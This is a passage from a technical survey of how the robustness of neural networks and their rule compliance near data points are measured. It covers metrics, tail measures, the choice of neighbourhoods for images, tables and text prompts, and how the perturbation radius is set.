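If the solver always decides, adversarial frequency equals AdI except when the nearest violations lie just outside the ball. At ε = 0.05, the output in B's square reaches 1 but never exceeds it, so B has no counterexample and doesn't count towards AdI. B still counts towards adversarial frequency because its largest safe radius is exactly 0.05. The adversarial frequency is therefore 0.75 and AdI is 0.5.

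Adversarial severity is harder to interpret. A smaller value is worse because it means the violations are closer, so a network with "low severity" in the ordinary sense has a high value of μ. The average also covers only the data points that fail, so it can get worse when the model improves. Suppose an engineer repairs the model around B without affecting the other points. The frequency improves from 0.75 to 0.5, but the severity worsens from 0.025 to 0.0125, even though no violation has moved closer.

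Bastani and colleagues' results for a network that classifies handwritten digits may show this effect. They retrained the network twice on counterexamples they found, with ε = 20 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Its estimated adversarial frequency fell from 7.15% to 5.03%, while the average distance to a violation (severity) fell from 12.4 to 11.7. They consider frequency more important than severity, which they recommend for comparing networks with similar frequencies.

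Finding the exact distance ρ takes a lot of computation, but an evaluator can bound it. Any counterexample gives an upper bound, and a proof that a ball around the data point contains no violations gives a lower bound. Bastani and colleagues' method searches only part of the input space for counterexamples, so it can overestimate ρ but never underestimate it. The true adversarial frequency on their test images may therefore be higher than reported.

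Violations can be rare even when the nearest one is close to the data point. Suppose a model adds 784 pixel values, and an image's total is 10 below the limit. Raising every pixel by 10/784, or about 0.013, brings the total to the limit, so violations begin about an eighth of the way to a radius of 0.1. But if each pixel changes independently and uniformly by up to 0.1 in either direction, the total has a standard deviation of only about 1.6, and fewer than one random neighbour in a billion would exceed the limit. The image therefore fails under CSat but would in practice get a perfect score under CAcc.

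### Which figures can exceed which

If the neighbourhood of a data point contains no violation, the point contributes 1 to CSat, CSec and CAcc alike, since neither a search nor a random draw can find what isn't there. If there is a violation, the point contributes 0 to CSat and at least 0 to the other two. Averaging over the data points gives

CSat ≤ CSec and CSat ≤ CAcc

These inequalities hold for any search and any random draw, but only if the measures use the same model, data points, constraint and radius. Unknown verdicts can't break them, because such verdicts only lower CSat. Casadio and colleagues measured CSec on networks with 100 hidden units but CSat on networks with 30, so the inequality doesn't apply to their two sets of figures. In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues computed CSat on a random sample of the test set and CSec on all of it, a design in which CSat could be slightly higher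 than CSec by chance.

CSec can be lower or higher than CAcc. With the search that missed only B's corner, CSec is 50%, below the expected CAcc of 65%. If the search had missed C's violations as well, CSec would have been 75%, above CAcc. This happens because CSec counts a data point only if the search finds no violation near it. It therefore excludes a point with a single known violation, even if almost all its neighbours satisfy the constraint, and fully counts a point where the search missed many violations.

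An evaluator can detect a poor search by comparing CAcc with CSec on the same data points. If CAcc is lower, then for at least one point the search missed a violation that random sampling found. If CSec is lower, the search may still have missed violations, as it missed B's corner in the example.

CAcc can also be higher or lower than satisfaction at the data points. It is lower in the example, at 65% against 75%. It would be higher for a test set with only a data point at (0.505, 0.505), which breaks the constraint although about 45% of its neighbours satisfy it. Satisfaction at the data points would then be 0% and the expected CAcc about 45%.

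### Three meanings of "constraint accuracy"

Published figures for "constraint accuracy" are not always comparable, because the name has been used for different measures. Fischer and colleagues used it for two measures in a single table in 2019. For a constraint on recorded inputs, it is the share of cases in which the constraint holds. For a constraint over neighbourhoods, it is the share of cases in which a search finds no violation. The two results for their car rule quoted earlier, one at the data points and one around them, both appear in that table as constraint accuracy.

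Later researchers each adopted one half of this usage. Casadio and colleagues took Fischer and colleagues' measure to be the search-based one and renamed it "constraint security". They used "constraint accuracy" for the measure on random neighbours. In *DeepSaDe*, Goyal and colleagues cite Fischer and colleagues' 2019 paper for the share of data points whose own prediction satisfies the constraint.

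| Source | Meaning of "constraint accuracy" | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues, for neighbourhoods | Share of data points where a search finds no violation | 50% |
| Casadio and colleagues | Average share of random neighbours that satisfy the constraint | about 65% |
| Goyal and colleagues, *DeepSaDe* | Share of data points that satisfy the constraint themselves | 75% |

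*DeepSaDe* also mistakenly states that the constraint accuracy and the adversity index of its new method are both zero by construction. This is true of the adversity index, for which zero is the best possible value, but the constraint accuracy is 100%, as the paper's results show.

Zhao uses another name, local probabilistic robustness, for the probability that a random neighbour keeps the class predicted at the data point. When the constraint is that the predicted class stays the same, this probability is 1 minus the local violation rate.

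Measures with the same name may cover different data points. Goyal and colleagues calculated AdI on the training data in *SaDe* but on the training and test data together in *DeepSaDe*, because they wanted the constraints to hold around all the data. Figures from training data can make a model look more robust than it is if its training penalised violations at or near those points.

### What an average hides

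CSat, CSec and CAcc each reduce the data points to one average. An expected CAcc of 65% could come from four data points that each have a violation rate of 35%. In the example, it comes from one point with no violations, two with moderate rates and one, D, whose neighbours all fail. For a lender, D would be an applicant for whom the model gives a forbidden answer after any small change to the application.

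A data point whose neighbours all fail becomes easier to miss as the number of data points grows. One model tested on 100 data points might have no violations around 99 of them, while every neighbour of the remaining point fails. Another might have a violation rate of 1% around each of its 100 points.

| Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected CAcc | 99% | 99% |
| CSat | 99% | 0% |
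| 95% quantile of the violation rates | 0% | 1% |
| Average rate of the worst 5% of points | 20% | 1% |
| Highest violation rate | 100% | 1% |

The two models have the same CAcc. The first has a much better CSat, but CSat doesn't show that one of that model's data points fails completely. Which model is preferable depends on whether frequency or the worst case matters more, and an evaluator needs the individual violation rates to see that there is a choice to make.

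Tail measures summarise the highest violation rates. The quantile at level q is the smallest value t such that at least a share q of the data points have a violation rate of t or less. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level q is the average violation rate among the share 1 − q of data points with the highest rates. If that share is not a whole number of points, the last point gets a fractional weight.

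For the four data points, the average violation rate is 35.2% and the 75% quantile is 28.1%. CVaR is 64.1% for the worst half of the points and 100% for the worst quarter, which consists of D alone. The quantile excludes D, so it would still be 28.1% if D's rate were 30% instead of 100%. In the comparison above, the 95% quantile makes the first model look better than the second for the same reason. CVaR includes the violation rates beyond the quantile, so it is the safer choice when a few data points may fail badly.

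Zhao lists both measures as ways to describe how bad the worst outputs are among the random neighbours of a single input. For example, a tenth of B's neighbours have outputs above 1.011, and those outputs average 1.040. To summarise a whole data set, Zhao averages the local probabilities over the inputs and allows a tail measure to replace the average within each neighbourhood. The result is still averaged over the inputs, so one bad data point can go unnoticed. Applying the tail measure to the data points' violation rates avoids this.

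Tail measures need more random neighbours per data point than an average does. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 neighbours around each point of the second model, where every true rate is 1%. By chance, some points will show three or four violations and others none. The five points with the most violations will have estimated rates averaging about 3.4%, more than three times the true value. The evaluator can get an unbiased estimate of their rates by drawing new neighbours around those five points and using only the new draws.

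## Which inputs count as near: images, tables and text

An evaluator who draws a neighbourhood around a data point to test classification or standard robustness is claiming that the model should treat all the inputs inside it alike, or nearly so. For a rule such as the loan rule, the inputs may deserve different decisions, and the evaluator is claiming only that each one could be a real applicant.

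If a neighbourhood contains inputs that don't belong there, a proof for the whole neighbourhood still covers the ones that do, but a counterexample may be an input that doesn't matter. If the neighbourhood leaves out inputs that do belong, any counterexample found is genuine, but a proof doesn't cover the missing inputs.

### Images: valid pixels and similar pictures

A ball around an image usually extends beyond the valid images. The background pixels of a handwritten digit have a brightness of 0, and a radius of 0.1 would let them fall to −0.1. In *A General Framework*, Flinkow and colleagues therefore keep only the part of the ball in which every pixel is between 0 and 1. For an image x with m pixels, that is

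[0, 1]ᵐ ∩ {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}

When the ball is cut to the valid pixel range, a black pixel can only become brighter, while a grey one can still change in both directions. If 600 of an image's 784 pixels are black, each of them loses half its interval, so the valid part is at most 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ of the original volume. An evaluator who drew neighbours uniformly from the uncut ball would practically never get a valid image.

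Even a valid neighbour need not look like the original. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Verification*, a study mainly about text, that a ball around an image can include distortions that make the picture unrecognisable. It also leaves out changes that people hardly notice. Take a white vertical stroke on a black background, two pixels wide and 20 pixels high, and shift it sideways by one pixel. One column of 20 pixels turns from white to black and another from black to white. If distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel, the shifted stroke is at distance 1, outside every ball with a smaller radius. Its Euclidean distance from the original is √40, or about 6.3. Noise that changes all 784 pixels by 0.2 gives a smaller Euclidean distance, 5.6.

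A ball represents a change in lighting better. If no pixel is brighter than 0.8, adding 0.2 to every pixel gives a picture within a radius of 0.2. But a ball of that radius also contains every picture in which each pixel has changed independently by up to 0.2.

The alternative is to define the neighbours by an operation and a limit on its size, such as all rotations of the image by up to 10 degrees. Researchers call such changes semantic perturbations. Setting the limit again requires a judgement about meaning, since a 6 turned by 10 degrees is still a 6 but a half-turn makes it a 9. Such neighbourhoods are still uncommon in research on the probability of violations. Of the 15 lines of work that Zhao tabulates, 12 use noise within a norm ball, two use semantic perturbations such as rotation and translation, and one changes characters in the prompts of an image generator.

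Verifiers that take a lower and an upper limit for each pixel can't easily handle a set of shifted or rotated images. Suppose the stroke may move one pixel to the left or right. Every pixel it touches is white in at least one of the three pictures and black in at least one other, so its limits have to be 0 and 1. The smallest box around the three pictures therefore contains an entirely black image, in which no model could be expected to recognise the stroke.

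### Tables: scaling, separate widths and categories

The features of a table have different units, so evaluators usually scale each one to run from 0 to 1 before they measure distance:

scaled value = (value − smallest recorded value) / (largest recorded value − smallest recorded value)

When each feature is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 means a tenth of the feature's recorded range, which depends on the most extreme records. If incomes run from 0 to 20,000 dollars, the radius is 2,000 dollars. If one applicant who earns 200,000 dollars is added, it becomes 20,000 dollars for everybody. Scaling also makes a tenth of the age range equivalent to a tenth of the income range, although a lender may know an applicant's age exactly and their income only roughly.

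A hyper-rectangle avoids this by giving each feature its own limits. It is the set

H(l, u) = {x′ : lᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every feature i}

If every feature has the limits xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε, the neighbourhood is a ball in the largest-change norm. With separate limits, an applicant's income might vary by 300 dollars and the sum requested by 2,000, while the age stays fixed because its two limits are equal. In Flinkow and colleagues' software, each data point has its own list of lower and upper limits. If a rule does not include a feature, the feature's limits come from the range of the data.

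Giving each feature its own width doesn't work for categories. Suppose a table records a credit history as 1 and its absence as 0. Around an applicant with the value 0, widening the neighbourhood to any radius below 1 adds only fractional values, which no applicant can have, and never tests the value 1. An evaluator who wants the credit history to vary should check the neighbourhood of the other features twice, once with the value 0 and once with the value 1.

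A feature with several categories usually takes up one column per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Changing an applicant's occupation from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) moves the input a distance of 1, √2 or 2, depending on the norm, however similar the two occupations are. Similarly, if applicants have between 0 and 5 children, one more child is a step of 0.2 on the scaled feature, so a radius of 0.1 includes fractional values but no other possible number of children.

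Some combinations of values can't exist even though each value is possible. In *Close to Reality*, Camilo da Silva, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2026) define the feasible region as the set of records that satisfy every rule about what can occur. This excludes a patient with negative blood pressure and a loan applicant under 18. The researchers found that existing methods for creating artificial training records for rare classes, including those that interpolate between real records, frequently produce infeasible ones. So an input can lie between real records and still be impossible, and a robustness check that changes features independently can also produce impossible inputs.

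Their own method learns limits for each class from a set of decision trees, but these limits would be unsuitable for a robustness check. In their example, approved loans require a credit score of at least 600, so the method rejects an artificial applicant with a score of 590. This suits the aim of producing more records that resemble approved ones, but people with a score of 590 exist, and they may be the neighbours for whom the model's decision changes. Limits for a robustness check have to come from knowledge of which applicants are possible, not from the pattern of past decisions.

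### One applicant and a counterexample that disappears

A hypothetical lender's model gives each applicant the score 3w − a + 2h and approves the loan if the score exceeds 1. Here a is total income and w is wages, both in units of 10,000 dollars, and h is 1 if the applicant has a credit history and 0 otherwise. An applicant with no credit history earns 4,600 dollars, all in wages. The score is 3 · 0.46 − 0.46 = 0.92, so the model refuses the loan, as the rule requires for incomes under 5,000 dollars.

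If the neighbourhood is a ball with a radius of 0.03 in the largest-change norm, with negative values of h removed, income and wages each run from 4,300 to 4,900 dollars, and h runs from 0 to 0.03. If the evaluator's formula treats any h below 0.5 as "no credit history", the rule applies to every neighbour, and the model must refuse them all.

| Neighbours included | Highest score | Where it occurs | Does the rule hold? |
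|---|---|---|---|
| The whole ball, without negative h | 1.10 | income 4,300, wages 4,900, h = 0.03 | no |
| Only those with h = 0 | 1.04 | income 4,300, wages 4,900, h = 0 | no |
| Only those with h = 0 and wages no higher than income | 0.98 | income 4,900, wages 4,900, h = 0 | yes |

A verifier that searched the whole ball could return an applicant whose credit history value h is 0.03 and whose wages exceed their total income. The conditions on h and on wages are both needed to exclude such counterexamples. If only the condition on wages applied, an applicant with 4,900 dollars in wages and h = 0.03 would still score 1.04.

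In this example, the model obeys the rule for every possible applicant, not only those near this record. When wages are no higher than income and h is 0, the score is at most 2a, which is below 1 whenever income is below 5,000 dollars. An evaluator who reported the first result would have sent an engineer to repair a model that already obeyed the rule.

The condition on wages doesn't fit a hyper-rectangle, because the upper limit for wages depends on the applicant's income. Such a condition gives a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The original rules for the gliding drone didn't fit a hyper-rectangle either, which Flinkow and colleagues describe as a limitation of their framework.

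For the applicant, the boundary cuts the square of incomes and wages along its diagonal, so a box that covers all the possible neighbours also includes the impossible half. The largest box that contains the applicant and no impossible neighbour has incomes from 4,600 to 4,900 dollars and wages from 4,300 to 4,600. It covers only half of the possible neighbours and misses the neighbour with 4,900 dollars in wages, which is the closest to approval.

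Choosing different features sometimes removes the difficulty. If the evaluator describes the applicant by wages and other income, every pair of non-negative amounts is possible, so constant limits are enough to exclude the impossible cases. The evaluator then adds the two amounts to get the total income that the model needs.

### Text: a region of vectors with few sentences in it

A text classifier works on numbers, so an embedding function first turns each sentence into a vector. Sentences with similar meanings should have vectors that are close together. But most vectors correspond to no sentence, and there is no general way to turn a vector back into a sentence. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap.

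One study examined two small classifiers that could act as filters in front of a chatbot. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, so that the chatbot can answer honestly, as the law may require. The other recognises medical questions. Each classifier receives a question as a vector of 30 numbers. The researchers drew a region around the vector of each relevant question and ran a verifier to prove that the classifier recognises every vector in the region.

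To test whether the regions contained anything besides the original questions, they also generated thousands of altered versions, with typing errors, missing words, a different word order and, for the medical questions, rewordings. They call the share of these versions whose vectors fell inside at least one region "generalisability". In the table, "proved" is the percentage of regions that the verifier proved free of errors, and "covered" is the generalisability across all regions, proved or not.

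| Region around each question | Robot: proved | Robot: covered | Medical: proved | Medical: covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67 | 1.95 | 97.86 | 0.09 |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 1.79 | 38.47 | 37.96 | 28.49 |
| Box around altered versions | 11.69 | 47.67 | 61.57 | 28.74 |

The smallest cubes have excellent proof rates but contain almost no altered inputs. For medical questions, they contained 10 of the 11,209 altered versions, so the proofs apply to hardly any question except the recorded ones. Their proof rates come from ERAN, a verifier that can fail to prove true statements, while the others come from Marabou, which is more precise.

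The boxes in the last row are built from altered versions of a sentence instead of a radius. The researchers altered a question several times, embedded all the versions, and used the smallest and largest value of each coordinate as the limits of a hyper-rectangle. As an invented example with only two coordinates, suppose "Are you a robot?" has the vector (0.20, 0.50), a version with a typing error has (0.30, 0.40), and a version with a repeated word has (0.25, 0.70). The box then runs from 0.20 to 0.30 in the first coordinate and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the second. It still contains vectors that don't correspond to any sentence, perhaps including the corner (0.30, 0.70). The smallest convex shape around the points would fit more tightly, but it takes too long to compute in many dimensions. The researchers instead rotated the coordinates to align the boxes better with the data.

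For the robot questions, the boxes and the larger cubes have nearly the same average volume, but the boxes had a higher proof rate and covered more of the altered questions, so the shape of the region mattered as well as its size. For the medical questions, the boxes covered 28 more versions than the larger cubes, a negligible gain, but the verifier proved far more of the boxes than of the cubes.

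A box's volume alone is a poor guide to how many altered versions it contains. A single box around all the robot questions, shrunk to exclude recorded sentences of other kinds, had about 2 × 10¹⁶ times the total volume of the smaller boxes. It covered 50.91% of the altered versions, only three percentage points more than the smaller boxes did. The verifier could not prove that the classifier was correct throughout the single box.

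Most of the robot boxes that contain altered questions had no proof, so coverage in this experiment doesn't mean protection. A later experiment counted only the altered questions inside proved boxes. It used classifiers trained to resist errors inside such boxes, and the chatbot Vicuna wrote some of the rewordings. With the best of three embedding models, the verifier proved 21.89% of the robot boxes and 73.47% of the medical ones, and the proved boxes contained 21.65% and 70.6% of the altered questions, respectively. The altered questions came from the same kinds of edits as the boxes, so the proved boxes might contain a smaller share of the questions that people type themselves.

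### When a reworded sentence changes its meaning

A box around rewordings of a sentence is useful only if the rewordings keep the sentence's meaning. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they like to chat to a human and asks "are you one?". The language model Vicuna reworded this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If a box contains both sentences, a proof that the classifier gives every point in it the correct label for the first sentence also proves that it misclassifies the second.

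Two annotators checked 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. For the robot questions, they judged that the label no longer fitted in 1% and 5% of the sentences altered by simple rules, but in 20% and 24% of those that Vicuna had reworded. They often disagreed about which sentences had changed class, partly because it isn't always clear which questions call for the chatbot to identify itself. If each of five rewordings has an independent 20% chance of changing the class, about two-thirds of the boxes would contain at least one such sentence.

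The researchers also measured what they call embedding error, the share of boxes that contain a sentence from the wrong class. The worst result was 3 boxes in 3,400. One of the unwanted sentences was "You a chump", an altered version of "Are you a chump?". This low figure may understate the problem, because the researchers checked only for altered versions of sentences that started out in the other class. If a question about robots lost its meaning when Vicuna reworded it, they still counted it as a question about robots.

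Filtering can remove some bad rewordings. Casadio and colleagues discarded those whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less to the original's. For the robot questions, this raised the share of proved boxes from 15.92% to 21.89%. But the filter relies on the same kind of embedding whose reliability is in question, and it accepted far more sentences than the annotators' similarity ratings would justify.

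### Prompts for large language models

The verifiers in these experiments examined only the small classifier, not the embedding model. Casadio and colleagues estimate that the best verifiers can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a large language model has. Evaluators of such models therefore usually define the neighbours as texts and run the model on a sample of them.

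In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) replace words at random positions in a sentence with words whose vectors have a similarity of at least 1 − ε to the original word's. They set ε to 0.35, for a minimum similarity of 0.65, and generate up to 1,000 versions of each sentence. They use the model's confidence in its second choice of class to estimate the probability that a random version changes the answer. The estimate depends on the confidence scores following a normal distribution, if necessary after a transformation, so it is not a strict bound. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" can also have similar vectors, because they occur in similar contexts. In tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, the neighbourhood may therefore include sentences for which the answer ought to change.

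Other evaluators reword whole texts with a language model and then check the meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) applies this to models that judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. A second language model removes rewordings that change the meaning, and a perfectly robust safety model would give all the remaining versions the same score. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) checks that each reworded prompt keeps the meaning and the task conditions, is in natural English and really changes the wording. The study reworded each of its 285 prompts once and compared results on 262. It found its results robust to these rewordings, but notes that other wordings could still have an effect.

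When only a few rewordings are tried, their number affects the result. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) counts both the questions on which a single rewording makes a model fail and those on which at least one of five equivalent rewordings does. If a model fails on each rewording with an independent probability of 10%, one rewording exposes a failure on 10% of the questions and five expose one on 41%. The count therefore depends on effort in the same way as constraint security.

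A small ball in the model's internal vector space would be an unsafe way to define a prompt's neighbours, because it would tend to leave out the most important ones. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) reports that the rewordings on which models do exceptionally badly tend to lie further from the original prompt in that space, although they have the same meaning.

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) offer a more general design in *Lumos*, a programming language for describing random prompts. The evaluator writes a program that composes prompts, for example by placing randomly chosen prefixes before a fixed request. The program draws prompts independently, the model answers them, and a check decides whether each answer meets the specification. A standard statistical method then uses the number of failures to calculate bounds on the failure rate over all the prompts the program could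 produce.

In one test, Chaudhary and colleagues specified that a language model must not reveal private email information. With 95% confidence, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 had at least a 24% chance of revealing it. This bound applies only to the stated distribution of prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues describe those prompts as adversarial, so the figure does not measure how often the model would leak information in ordinary use. A lower bound on the chance of failure is enough to establish a problem, but an evaluator would need an upper bound to show that a model is safe.

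A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, which adds a second source of chance. For the email test, Chaudhary and colleagues combined their random prompts with *BEAVER* (2025), a verifier that bounds the probability that a model's answer to one prompt satisfies a rule. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise bounds the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt. Such bounds alone don't cover neighbouring prompts. Conversely, an overall failure rate is the same for a model that always fails on a quarter of the prompts and one that fails a quarter of the time on every prompt.

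### The neighbours and their probabilities

Two evaluators who agree on the set of neighbours can still report different violation rates, because the rate also depends on how often each neighbour occurs, as in the earlier triangular density example.

Suppose an evaluator can place any combination of ten optional sentences before a request, which gives 1,024 possible prompts. The model reveals an email address only when two particular sentences are both present, so a quarter of the possible prompts are counterexamples. If a program that samples these prompts includes each sentence independently with a probability of one half, the model fails on 25% of the sampled prompts on average. If the probability is one tenth, it fails on 1%, although the set of possible prompts is the same.

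The distribution can also depend on a detail of the software. For a black pixel and a radius of 0.1, one program might add a random change between −0.1 and 0.1 and set negative results to 0. About half the black pixels then stay black, and the average increase in brightness is 0.025. Another program might draw directly from the valid interval from 0 to 0.1, which brightens practically every black pixel, by 0.05 on average. Both programs draw neighbours from the same set, but the second makes a black background noticeably lighter.

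With reworded text, the set of neighbours is hard to separate from their probabilities, because both depend on the language model that writes the rewordings. The model's instructions and the filter applied to its output determine which versions can appear, but the model produces some of those versions more often than others. A model that writes fluent standard English will rarely produce the misspelt or clumsy questions that some users type. An evaluator who wants the failure rate for those users has to add such questions and give them a realistic share of the sample.

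## Choosing the radius

A neighbour within 0.05 of a data point is also within 0.1 of it, so any violation at the smaller radius is also a violation at the larger one. As ε grows, therefore, CSat never rises and AdI never falls. Undecided cases can break this pattern in published figures, but an evaluator can correct the figures, because a proof at one radius also holds at every smaller radius and a counterexample also counts at every larger one. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, treats the vulnerable inputs as a set that grows with the distance allowed, and points out that summary figures such as robust accuracy don't show how it grows.

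CAcc can rise or fall as the radius grows. Suppose a model with one feature breaks its constraint only at inputs between 0.04 and 0.05 above the data point. These inputs make up 10% of the neighbourhood at ε = 0.05 and 5% at ε = 0.1, so the expected CAcc rises from 90% to 95%. CSat is zero at both radii. Such a rise is probably unusual in practice. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) compares measures based on random neighbours with one based on the worst case, and all of them fell as the radius grew.

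If CSec rises with the radius, the search has missed counterexamples, because the larger ball contains every counterexample in the smaller one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), on models that read marked ballots, describes a network whose measured accuracy under attack was 0 at a radius of 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255. The true accuracy at 255/255 was therefore also 0.

### The same models at two radii

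The experiment in *SaDe* shows how much the radius can matter. Goyal and colleagues used the Beatles, loan and expense rules described earlier as constraints. In their data, 60 of the 793 songs, 30 of the 614 loan decisions and 862 of the 1,000 households break these rules. Each song and household has 13 features, and each loan application has 11.

All the models were linear, with a separate function for each genre or kind of spending. The researchers trained some with a penalty for breaking the rule at training records. For the two classification tasks, they also tried a second penalty, semantic loss. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and repeated the experiment ten times with five-fold cross-validation. They then used Z3, a general solver for logical and arithmetic formulas, to search for a counterexample near each training record, measuring distance by the largest change in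 any feature.

| Task | Penalty | AdI at 0.01 | AdI at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music genre | ordinary | 0.007 | 0.089 |
| Music genre | semantic loss | 0.007 | 0.024 |
| Loan approval | either | 0 | 0 |
| Expense prediction | ordinary | 0.056 | 0.775 |

Goyal and colleagues' own method restricts the solver to parameters for which the rule holds at every input within the recorded ranges, so its AdI is 0 at any radius that stays within them. On test records that obey the rules, it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary penalty, correctly classifying 80.8% of songs compared with 82.9%, and 78.0% of loans compared with 78.4%.

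Within a radius of 0.1, no applicant with a credit history has a neighbour without one, so the loan rule holds vacuously around all of them. Only applicants without a credit history could have had a counterexample nearby, which makes the zeros for loans weaker evidence of robustness than they look.

For expenses, increasing the radius tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, raised AdI nearly fourteenfold, from 0.056 to 0.775. Because the models were linear, the most a margin can fall within the radius is ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, as with the linear scores described earlier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for other norms. As long as the limits on the features don't interfere, a household has a counterexample nearby when its margin is smaller than this amount. The amount grows in proportion to ε, but the number of households with smaller margins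 depends on how the margins are spread. About 72% of the households had their nearest violation between 0.01 and 0.1 away. From these two measurements alone, AdI at 0.05 could be anywhere from 0.056 to 0.775.

### Whether 0.1 is small

Goyal and colleagues chose radii that were small compared with the average distance between two training records, which was 0.89 for songs and 0.77 for households. They reasoned that a counterexample so close to a record must resemble it.

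The average distance is a poor guide, because in this norm it mostly reflects the number of features. Two random records with 13 independent features, each spread evenly from 0 to 1, differ by 0.33 on average in any one feature, but their largest difference averages 0.76. The average of 0.77 for households is therefore about what unrelated records would give.

Categorical features raise the average distance further. Two households with the same income and number of children are at distance 1 if they differ in a single yes-or-no feature. With three independent, evenly split yes-or-no features, 87.5% of pairs differ in at least one of them, so the average distance is at least 0.875 whatever the other features are. This average doesn't show whether a tenth of the income range is a small change.

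It is better to compare ε with the distance from a record to its nearest neighbour in the data. If ε is smaller, every counterexample is closer to its record than any other recorded household is. Among 1,000 of the random records just described, this distance is typically about 0.35, less than half the average distance between pairs, so a radius of 0.1 would still be small. However, real households resemble one another more than random records do, and Goyal and colleagues don't report this distance for their data.

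Categories can also distort the nearest-record distance, since a household is at distance 1 from its nearest neighbour if no other household has the same categories. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing only records with the same categories. Even then, duplicate records make the distance zero, and collecting more records shrinks it, although a household with a slightly lower income is as realistic as before. An evaluator can use the nearest-record distance to detect a radius that is far too large, but needs another justification for the radius they choose.

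### Measurement error, visibility and convention

A radius based on measurement error has a clear meaning. If applicants round their income to the nearest 100 dollars, the true income may be up to 50 dollars higher or lower. Checking the model within 50 dollars of the reported income then shows whether the decision could depend on the rounding. Each feature has its own error, so the neighbourhood is a box with its own width for each feature. These radii can be much smaller than the ones researchers usually choose. An image stored with 256 brightness levels has a rounding error of at most 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the common radius of 8/255, although camera noise would justify a larger one.

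For images, researchers more often base the radius on human vision. Bastani and colleagues wanted changes too small to affect how people classify a picture, and used 20/255 for both digits and photographs. Such changes may still be visible, since people can read a digit through noise. On the ballots, changes of up to 8/255 were imperceptible, those of 16/255 were noticeable and those of 32/255 were easy to detect. These limits may not apply to other pictures. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 and repeats some of its experiments at 8/255. The larger radius slightly lowered the test accuracy of the robust models but did not change the main conclusions.

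Many evaluators adopt the radius that others use. Two especially common choices are 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Both appear in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), whose training method many later researchers copied. The convention was not yet settled that year, since *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used 0.3 for MNIST but 0.05, or nearly 13/255, for CIFAR-10. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues described 8/255 as the most common choice for CIFAR-10.

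Using the same radius across studies makes their results comparable, but it doesn't make that radius right for any particular application. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found no rigorous justification for the usual radius of 0.03. One earlier paper had argued that the true label should stay the same within the radius, but that argument would justify many other values equally well.

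### The ceiling set by conflicting labels

For classification robustness, an evaluator can calculate an upper limit on the radius ε from the data. Two data points with different labels can't both pass if they are no more than 2ε apart. If they are 0.15 apart, for example, ε has to be below 0.075 for both to pass.

An evaluation with one such pair is still meaningful, but at least one of the two points must fail. If 1,000 data points contain 15 conflicting pairs that share no points, no model can have a CSat above 98.5%. For images with brightness from 0 to 1, the radius in the largest-change norm also has a limit, whatever the dataset. At ε = 0.5, the uniformly grey image lies in every neighbourhood, so only points from one class can pass.

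In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images with different labels come to each other in four data sets. They call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. The last column of the table gives the limit on the radius, which is half the smaller distance in each row.

| Data set | Usual radius | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Limit |
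|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The usual radii are all below the limits, as is 0.3, the more common choice for MNIST. For the last two data sets, Yang and colleagues left out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Including even one such duplicate would make the strict limit zero.

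Data are r-separated if points of different classes are at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues prove that for such data there is a model that is both accurate and robust at every radius below r. Their proof uses a classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest data point. An input less than r from one data point is more than r from every data point of another class, so it gets the correct class.

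This classifier requires the labels of all the data points, including those in the test set, so the proof doesn't show how to train such a model. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) adds that, in separated data, an example can be closer to another class than to the other examples of its own class. A classifier that relied on those other examples would misclassify it.

Classes can be less well separated in tables than in images. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 data sets and found that five contained records with very similar features but different labels. In the worst case, separating the classes would have required removing 32% of the records. The study counted a data set as separated even at r = 0.00001, so a table can pass that test and still be unsuitable for a radius of 0.01.

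Pairs of records can also reveal instability in a particular model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that the share of inputs whose output stays the same throughout their neighbourhoods is at most

1 − Pr[h(X) ≠ h(X′) and d(X, X′) ≤ ε]

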